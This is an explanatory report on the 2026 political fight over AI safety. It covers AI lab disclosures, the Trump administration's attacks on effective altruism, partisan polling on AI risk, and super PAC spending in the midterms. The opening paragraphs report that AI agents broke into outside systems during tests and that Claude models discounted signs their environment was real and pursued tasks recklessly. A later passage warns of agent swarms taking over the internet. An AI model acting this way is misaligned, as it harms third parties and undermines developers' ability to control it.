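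Anthropic made a similar disclosure about a week later. By September 9 it had reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It found no attempt at concealment, but it did find that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests while they added safeguards.

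The break-ins are strong evidence that a company can temporarily lose control of its agents, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, partly because Anthropic's models were being tested on hacking at the time. Still, advocates had warned for years that capable systems might do harmful things their developers hadn't intended, and several systems had now done so.

On July 28, about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow down automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Amodei also signed it. In early August, the administration set up a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Officials then seemed to think the risks deserved at least some attention.

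### The warnings of September 8 to 12

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

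*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Coxon's complaint that researchers can see the hazards but feel pressure to continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He didn't claim that the companies' safety work was fake.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate that nobody can check as they would a measurement. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but he said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. His statement about the missing plan is harder to dismiss than his estimate, because he runs the work he was describing and had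 no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, answered Coxon on September 10. He told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment and extinction. He thought the free market could limit the harm, along with cooperation among companies and with the government, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Markets punish companies whose products hurt their customers, who can buy elsewhere, but a company broken into by someone else's AI agent may not be a customer of the agent's developer.

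On September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Over the previous few months, he had become convinced that the risks required more caution than Anthropic had shown. His most specific warning was that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic so they could verify its safety practices, and asked other companies to do the same.

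His rivals responded within hours, according to a timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon. He had already told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay's direction but said the details still needed work.

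Amodei proposed slowing AI development, but he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. He was closer to the administration than its attacks on him suggest. Both thought the United States had to stay in front, but Amodei wanted to use some of that lead to work on safety.

### Trump calls the danger a hoax

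Trump's first response was fairly mild. Reporters at his golf course in Ireland asked him on September 13 whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that wouldn't happen, but he also said, "We could put guardrails." His main point was that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins".

On Monday, September 14, he went much further, writing on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster." He said he was now exposing the idea that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into American cities. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change. He also grouped them with his impeachments and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. That day he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia,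 "The whole thing is a hoax." He dismissed the warnings again a week later and promised to speed up work on superintelligence, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

Calling a warning a hoax accuses people of deliberate deception, which is more serious than accusing them of being wrong. Trump could reasonably have argued that Amodei's timetable was much too short, or that a slowdown would help China more than it improved anyone's safety. But the companies themselves had admitted to the break-ins, and Hubinger and Coxon seem to believe what they wrote. Their immediate worry was software that can hack, and they hadn't warned of robots marching into cities.

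Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). His allies could answer with David Sacks's old charge of regulatory capture. Coxon's posts suggest a different answer. If each company is racing because it expects the others to race, all of them might prefer a rule that slows everyone down, even though none wants to slow down alone.

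The administration also had an economic reason to resist. Forlini reported that officials feared a slowdown could sink the stock market, which AI companies' shares had pushed up.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The campaign's best-known attack was a post on X early that week from the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Michael: "Americanism, not effective altruism. The United States will continue to be AI DOMINANT!" According to Scribner, Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". He had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the previous fall, and by the time of the post the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

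News reports on the campaign also quoted Pete Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric", but he wrote that in February, when he denounced Anthropic over its contract.

The Pentagon's post was one of a series of government memes promoting AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thought Trump had made the argument about AI safety starkly personal. Other people joined in with online posts about effective altruists who support open borders or think gender is a social construct. Some effective altruists do hold those views, which are unrelated to AI.

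Effective altruism was a convenient target because few Americans had heard of it, its most famous donor was in prison, and 70% of its members leaned left. Musk and Altman had also asked for a slowdown, but Musk had helped elect Trump and Altman had worked closely with his administration. It was easier to attack a movement that neither man belonged to. Forlini described the attacks as culture-war rhetoric meant to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation.

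It is fair to ask about the beliefs of people who give warnings, because the public has to rely partly on experts' judgment about extinction, and values can affect judgment. But where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that would be true even if every effective altruist had poor judgment.

### The memo

The most detailed version of the case against the movement was a memo that circulated in the White House in the week of September 21. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, reported that a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House had written it. The adviser wanted to persuade Trump that effective altruism was a fringe movement, cut off from mainstream America. The table compares the main charges with what effective altruists believe and fund.

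| Charge | Assessment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" | Mostly accurate | Their donors paid for much of the AI safety field, and members filled many of its jobs. Geoffrey Hinton and others came to the same fears separately. |
| They put foreigners before citizens | Exaggerated | They count all lives equally. They often give abroad because a donation usually saves more lives in a poor country. |
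| They put shrimp before families | Exaggerated | Some pay for better treatment of farmed shrimp. Many give nothing to animal causes. |
| They put hypothetical future people before the living | Exaggerated | This is close to what some longtermists believe, but much of the movement's money goes to people who are ill or poor now. |
| They put "possible machine minds over Americans" | Mostly false | Some study whether AI systems could have feelings. This is a small research subject, not the movement's agenda. |
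| Dario Amodei helped to build the movement | Mostly false | He signed its giving pledge and advised its largest AI funder, but he didn't found it and says he isn't a member. |

The charge about foreigners reflects a real moral disagreement. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who saw a child drowning in a shallow pond would wade in, even if it ruined their shoes. He thinks people in rich countries are always in a similar position, because they can save distant children cheaply with bed nets against malaria. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) credits donors who follow charity evaluators such as GiveWell with directing $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is roughly $4,100 per life.

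A nationalist can accept that we should save the child in the pond and still think we owe more to our own citizens than to strangers abroad. That view is especially reasonable for government officials, whose job is to serve one country. It's a weaker objection to private donors, who can give a tenth of their income to foreigners and still put their families first with the rest. It has little bearing on the dangers of AI, which threaten Americans too.

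The argument for helping shrimp is that farms raise hundreds of billions of them a year, so if there is a fair chance that shrimp can suffer, a cheap change in how farmers kill them might prevent a great deal of pain. Many people, including some effective altruists, find this absurd. But the people who fund this work are choosing between charities and aren't asking anyone to neglect their children.

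80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organization, has published an analysis of whether future AI systems could deserve moral consideration. It treats mistakes in both directions as dangerous, since people might mistreat a machine that can suffer or make sacrifices for one that feels nothing. A conservative who dislikes the idea of rights for machines might share the concern about needless sacrifices.

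The weakest charge concerned Amodei. His personal and family ties to the movement, which the memo's author called "the Anthropic knot", are real, but they make him a sympathizer rather than a founder. The memo also brought up abortion, on which effective altruists have no shared position, and veganism, which is common among them. According to Curi and Caputo, the memo didn't directly connect either one to Amodei.

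The administration wasn't united against Anthropic. About two weeks before the memo circulated, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the company was on good terms with the administration again after a "kerfuffle". Michael said he was glad Anthropic had fixed its problems with the rest of the government, though not with the Pentagon.

### Did effective altruists coordinate the warnings?

On the night of the chief executives' statements, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". On October 29, Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

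To prove premeditation, Wang would need evidence from before those events, such as messages planning Coxon's resignation, a payment to him, or a draft of his posts in somebody else's files. Evidence that the chief executives had agreed on their statements in advance would also help, though it would implicate the companies more than the movement. Wang's evidence mostly concerns careers, donations and forum accounts.

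The letter is his best evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* openly acknowledged organizational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode had sponsored California's SB 1047. So people with strong links to effective altruism did help to organize the letter. Getting 1,300 employees of rival companies to sign the same letter takes coordination, and in this case it was ordinary and public.

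Some of the other links are much weaker:

- Wang notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. But Hedley held that job in 2024 and 2025, years after the Future Fund had collapsed.
- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. That institute promotes faster technological progress, so it's an odd place to look for a plot to slow AI down.
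- Adler gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group backed mainly by Anthropic. This suggests that he and Anthropic agree about AI policy. They could do so without planning anything together.
- Anthropic ranks first among contributors to the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and second among contributors to the Democrat Ted Lieu. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings add up gifts from a company's employees and its political committee.

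Wang also notes that Lieu introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems only two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, and that Obernolte introduced his FRONTIER Act the same day. Lieu's speed suggests that somebody was already working on the idea. Obernolte's timing is less suspicious because he had published a draft in June.

The theory is weakest at explaining why its supposed participants acted as they did. OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own. Coxon attacked Anthropic as it was preparing to sell shares, even though members of the movement Coxon was supposedly helping owned many of them. Musk and Altman had been feuding for years. Berkowitz offered a simpler explanation for the chief executives' behavior, based on self-interest and requiring no secret plan: the public and Congress were turning against AI, and companies that volunteered to slow down might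 avoid a harsher crackdown.

Effective altruists did have influence over the longer term. Singer, who helped to launch the movement, wrote that it had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for pacing. He meant this as praise, but it is close to what the memo's author meant by a pipeline. The movement had spent a decade funding research on loss of control and encouraging people to work at AI companies. This prepared many of the people who reacted to the break-ins, but it doesn't show that anyone told them what to say in September.

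Opponents had made a similar accusation about conservatives earlier in the year. Humans First is an AI safety group that campaigns among Trump's supporters. In May, more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins, which made some Trump allies suspect an "astroturf" campaign, one that rich donors disguise as a popular movement. Supporters deserve to know who started a group, but Bannon had opposed the technology companies long before the letter.

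### Republicans who disagreed, and critics on the left

The Republican Party didn't adopt the president's view. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously, and members of Congress pressed Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. Other Republicans doubted the companies' motives. Chief executives invite that suspicion when they build a technology they warn could be catastrophic, and those who also ask for regulation may hope to write the rules themselves.

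A person can distrust the AI companies without doubting that AI is dangerous, though Trump conflated the two. Coxon distrusted the companies because he thought the danger was real. A Republican who agreed with him on both points would want stricter rules than Amodei proposed and less input from Anthropic in writing them.

Some conservatives disliked the movement for reasons unrelated to China or growth. In *Effective altruism*, Carroll (2026) called the movement "the atheist religion of the global tech elite". His complaint is consistent with the religious objections to AI that had made other conservatives allies of the AI safety advocates. Someone can believe that engineers shouldn't try to build a mind greater than man's and also distrust secular philosophers who calculate the value of human lives.

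Democrats and the left were also divided. Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous" and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) criticized the administration and effective altruism from the left. Gyauch-Lewis mocked the administration for its hostility to "both effectiveness and altruism", but argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. This was nearly the opposite of the memo's objection that effective altruists gave too much to strangers.

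This argument has some merit, as does the older socialist complaint that the movement seldom asks how its donors got rich. But it explains less about the fight in September, because oligarchs who wanted only to protect their wealth would have had little reason to fund years of work on regulating the industry that was making them richer.

Another left-wing objection came from Biddle (2026), who argued in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that technology leaders were too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger that had just arisen between two nuclear powers. Military AI deserves more attention than it gets, but people can worry about both dangers. Anthropic had lost its place at the Pentagon partly because it refused to let Claude control weapons without adequate human supervision.

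### From October to December

In a defense of the movement published on October 20, Singer said that he was not an "AI doomer" and thought AI could go well, but that effective altruists had been right to warn a decade earlier that AI systems might not do what people wanted. He contrasted the lives saved by the movement's donations with the deaths likely to result from the administration's cuts to foreign aid. Wang's investigation was published on October 29. Polls taken after the campaign began showed little sign that it had reassured the public about AI.

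Meanwhile, part of the government was taking the break-ins seriously. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The investigation could be a way to put pressure on companies that had annoyed the president, or a proper regulatory response to AI agents breaking into other people's computers.

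Sacks's question of whether the companies would slow down on their own was a fair test, although a company that slows down first risks losing customers to one that doesn't. The results so far are mixed. Anthropic released new models in November, but on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. On December 4, nearly three months after the two companies' leaders had called for a slower pace, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on that measure and offered to cooperate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies could easily game it.

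## Whether voters divide by party over AI risk

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, and the difference seems to have grown during 2026. But majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, and the parties hardly differ on whether the government should keep it under human control. The administration attacked effective altruism in September 2026, but probably no more than 2% of American adults knew what it was in early 2025.

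### Worry

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, ten days after Trump called the danger of AI a hoax. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and probably about five for each party, so chance alone can't explain the 22-point gap.

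On another question in the same poll, similar shares of both parties, and about eight in ten adults overall, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China. A Republican can therefore want people to stay in control of AI and still oppose slowing it down, for fear that China would pull ahead. Some people may also have answered the question about speed based on their view of Trump, who had promised a few days earlier to speed up work on superintelligence.

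The gap was about as wide when YouGov asked how serious the risks were. In its September 18–21 poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These figures leave out people with milder concerns, so the other 71% of Republicans were not necessarily unconcerned.

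Polls on extinction give very different totals depending on the wording:

- In a Politico poll published in mid-September, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival.
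- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

People can be somewhat concerned about a risk without thinking it likely, and can think it likely without acting on it. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Among those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, the figure was about 7%, so even they mostly choose candidates for other reasons.

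### Regulation and trust

Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans say the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% overall took this view.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found even broader support in September. It asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 86% said yes while 9% said no. Even if all the opponents were Republicans, and Republicans were only a quarter of adults, opponents would be little more than a third of the party. But the question mentioned only one drawback, and Republican support would probably have been lower if Quinnipiac had added that China might not have to meet the same standards.

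Few people wanted to end AI development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow development. A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

Voters are less sure which party should write the rules. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, while 67% disapproved.

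Fox News (2026) got much more partisan answers from 1,001 registered voters in April. Democrats led Republicans 51% to 46%, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. This is probably because the poll gave voters little chance to say "neither". Voters mostly pick their own party when they have to choose, but many would rather not choose, so the parties don't seem to own this issue the way they own abortion or guns.

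In January 2026, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so Republicans may have gained confidence when Trump took office while Democrats lost it, leaving the total unchanged.

### Local officials

The best evidence that the parties disagree more about AI policy than about AI's danger comes from surveys of elected officials in counties, cities and townships. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 others in 2023, after it. Several of the researchers work at GovAI, the institute that Ted Cruz wanted investigated.

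Researchers asked people about 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, including surveillance, job losses and war between great powers. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, they found a clear party gap on only two, physical health and quality of life. Republicans were slightly more pessimistic than Democrats about both.

Democrats and Republicans differed clearly on 13 of the 15 policy proposals. The results imply that, on a five-point scale of agreement, Democrats were about 0.7 points more favorable than Republicans to government regulation of AI in general and about 0.6 points more favorable to rules that make AI systems safe, robust and fair. The widest gap, about 1.7 points, was over a universal basic income. The parties disagreed about welfare and taxes long before AI was a widespread concern, so much of this gap probably reflects old views about government.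 Stricter data privacy had 80% support and no clear party gap.

Republican officials also became much more favorable to regulation in a year:

| Share who thought the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 points | 16 points |

Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each year, and the difference between the parties' increases could be due to chance. Extinction was not among the 17 effects they asked about. The officials also answered before AI safety had a strong partisan reputation, so the survey is a poor guide to what they think now. But it does suggest that persuading a Republican that AI is dangerous may not persuade them to support a federal agency.

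### Who has heard of effective altruism

Rethink Priorities, which also runs the EA Survey, polls the general public about effective altruism in a series called Pulse. Its report *Pulse* covers the first poll, of 4,890 adults between July and September 2024. The second had about 5,600 respondents between February and April 2025. Rethink Priorities adjusted both polls' results to match the adult population, including its party makeup.

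The survey tests awareness in stages, first asking people to pick the terms they have heard of from a list. About 12% pick effective altruism, but 8% pick "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term that Rethink Priorities made up. Many people evidently recognize the separate words and assume they have heard the phrase.

Respondents who say they understand the term must then explain it in their own words, and definitions copied from the internet don't count. Awareness falls to between 1% and 2% if Rethink Priorities accepts answers that only hint at the movement's ideas. It is about 1% if answers must clearly refer to the movement, for example by mentioning its scandals or the idea of doing the most good through charity or careers.

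One percent of 5,600 people is 56, far too few to compare Democrats who know the movement with Republicans who do. Rethink Priorities therefore read a short description to people who hadn't heard of effective altruism and asked what they thought of it:

| Positive about the description | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% |

Only 10% of Republicans were negative about effective altruism in 2025, and the rest were neutral. Their support fell more than a year before the September campaign, so the campaign can't have caused the drop. One possible cause is the fight over Trump's foreign aid cuts at the time, since the survey's description of the movement mentioned global poverty. That description was also friendly, presenting the movement as using "reasoning and evidence" to do good. Republicans who first heard of it from a post that contrasted it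 with Americanism would probably have liked it less.

Effective altruism is unlikely to decide many votes, because 98% of adults can't explain what it is. Anyone who wants to turn voters against it has to explain it first, and many will stop listening before the explanation is finished. Sam Bankman-Fried would be an easier target, since 20% of adults claimed to have heard of him.

The movement's name can matter a great deal in Washington, where a few hundred officials and staff members decide who gets a meeting, a contract or a government job. They are far more likely than voters to have read about the movement. Public awareness has probably risen since September 2026, but someone would have to repeat the stricter test to know by how much.

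### Before and after September 2026

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but by June 2025 about 50% of each party said so. On other questions, Democrats were already more worried. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports that in the second Pulse survey, Democrats agreed most with statements about AI's risks, followed by independents and then Republicans. Even so, the average respondent slightly opposed speeding up AI development to get its benefits sooner.

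In 2026, several pollsters asked whether AI was moving too fast. The first row below comes from YouGov (2026), the second from a later YouGov poll, and the third from AP-NORC.

| Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Most of the decline in Republican concern had happened by July, two months before Trump called the danger a hoax. After that, Republican concern barely changed and Democrats became more worried. If the campaign was meant to calm Republicans, these figures suggest it had little effect. It may even have alarmed Democrats, because Trump's dismissal of the danger gave them a new reason to worry.

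But the pollsters gave people different choices. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% weren't sure. About 11% of respondents in YouGov's July poll gave no view on the pace, compared with almost nobody in AP-NORC's September poll. If we leave these people out, the share who thought AI was moving too fast seems to fall by ten points, from 75% in February to 71% in July and about 65% in September. With them included, it looked flat all year. Neither version is clearly right, because unsure people might not split like everyone else when a pollster makes them choose.

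It's safer to compare polls by the same pollster. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%, which is no real change.

Even a clear change in September wouldn't show what effect the campaign had. The campaign coincided with news of the break-ins, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' call for a slower pace. The midterm elections were also approaching, and data centers had become an issue in major races. All of this reached the whole country at once, so no group of voters had heard the warnings without also hearing Trump's reply.

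For the same reason, a flat line doesn't prove that the campaign failed. The warnings could have raised fear by five points while Trump lowered it by five. Party membership may also have changed. If Republicans who were worried about AI became disillusioned with Trump and started calling themselves independents, the remaining Republicans would look calmer even though nobody had changed their mind about AI. Pollsters could rule that out by interviewing the same people before and after.

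### Testing the effect of party cues

Supporters of a party may form opinions using party cues, which are information about where the party or its leaders stand. Hatz and colleagues cite research on other subjects suggesting that once an issue is polarized, people tend to follow their party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments. They worried that this could happen with AI.

An experiment could measure how Republicans' support for an AI proposal changes when they learn who backs or opposes it. Researchers would describe a proposal, such as mandatory safety tests for frontier models, to a large number of Republicans randomly divided into three groups. They would tell the first group nothing about who supported it, the second that Trump opposed it, and the third that effective altruists supported it. Because the groups were random, any difference in support beyond sampling error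 would come from the cue. Responses in the third group would also show whether the movement's name puts off people who have never heard of it.

Such an experiment would need nearly 1,600 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. That is probably more than twice the number of Republicans in AP-NORC's whole poll.

None of the polls described above can supply this number, because none varied what people heard about the parties' positions. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), a survey of 1,756 Americans, examined partisanship but didn't vary this either. It asked how companies should adjust what AI systems produce, and found the strongest support for accuracy and safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected Republicans to resist adjustments for fairness, which sound ideological, but to be more open to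 safety. That is a reasonable guess about what Republicans already believe, but it can't show how many would change their answer after hearing from Trump.

An experiment that used only Trump's position would also give Republicans a more consistent cue than they get in real life. Republicans who follow politics have heard Trump call the danger a hoax, but they have also heard Steve Bannon ask for a ban on superintelligence.

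## The 2026 midterm elections and the money spent on AI policy

Two rival networks of super PACs spent more than $50 million on the 2026 congressional elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, and Public First wanted stronger safeguards. They fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Public First's candidate lost to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either network had supported in close races lost.

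### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors who had endorsed Trump in 2024, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

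The network copied Fairshake, a group of cryptocurrency super PACs, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake collects a huge fund, uses it against candidates who want strict rules, and gives to allies in both parties. Such a fund can also influence politicians it never attacks, because they know they could be targeted next.

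Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Carson is the Democrat who led Americans for Responsible Innovation during the fight over state AI laws, and Stewart is a former Republican congressman from Utah. Each runs the arm that supports his own party's candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light regulation under one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal block on state laws without them |
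| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and some of its employees |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Related nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

### Who paid for Public First

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By November, its gifts had reached $40 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic's employees, including Amodei, gave that super PAC about $3.2 million in total, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

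Most of Public First Action's money came from donors other than Anthropic. The group said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). As a nonprofit, Public First Action can keep its donors anonymous and pass their money to super PACs, which then list only Public First Action as the source.

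Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this arrangement, although Transformer's main funder also pays for much AI safety work. It pointed out that a group whose top policy issue was "Accountability and Transparency" was hiding its donors, while Leading the Future's main super PAC named all of its donors. The transfers grew after the article. By the end of September, the nonprofit had given the three super PACs about $24 million, roughly four-fifths of everything they had raised, according to filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

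Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. If the group kept to this, other donors must have supplied nearly all of the $24 million. Even so, Anthropic's money can free other donors' money for elections by paying for staff, polls and advertisements about issues.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, so the company could say it was staying out of the midterms even though he was one of the largest donors.

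Only a few people had given to Public First's super PACs under their own names, and Transformer described them as linked to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. Opponents can therefore fairly say that people close to effective altruism helped fund the network, but nobody outside it can tell how much of the anonymous money came from the same circle.

### Whether the money was bipartisan

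By December 1, Public First's Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million on candidates and its Republican arm had spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The Democratic arm accounted for about 70% of the total, which makes Public First look like a mainly Democratic operation with a smaller Republican branch.

But $15 million of the Democratic money went to a single candidate, Alex Bores. Excluding that money, the Republican arm spent more than twice as much as the Democratic arm. It also supported more candidates, eight to the Democratic arm's five. The money for Bores didn't help Democrats against Republicans, since he was running against other Democrats in one of the safest Democratic areas in the country.

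In Florida's 25th District, each network backed the opposite party from the one its reputation would suggest. Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and spent $740,000 against one of his Republican rivals. Leading the Future supported the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz.

Public First Action also announced a $15 million campaign to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. It began with more than $7 million in advertisements featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Hawley wasn't up for election in 2026, so the advertisements featuring him were meant to reward his support for AI safeguards rather than win a seat. Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, had help from both sides. KERA News (2026) reported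 that Leading the Future had funded a group supporting him. If Public First Action spent the whole $15 million, the network's known spending was greater for Republicans than for Democrats.

So Public First was bipartisan in practice, and more so than Anthropic's employees, whose direct campaign donations by March had all gone to Democrats. Leading the Future also supported both parties, spending $9.3 million for Republicans and $7.2 million for Democrats by July, plus about $8 million against Bores.

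### Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI models. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future saw his campaign as a chance to show other legislators what could happen to them if they wrote such laws, while Public First saw it as a chance to show that they would have protection.

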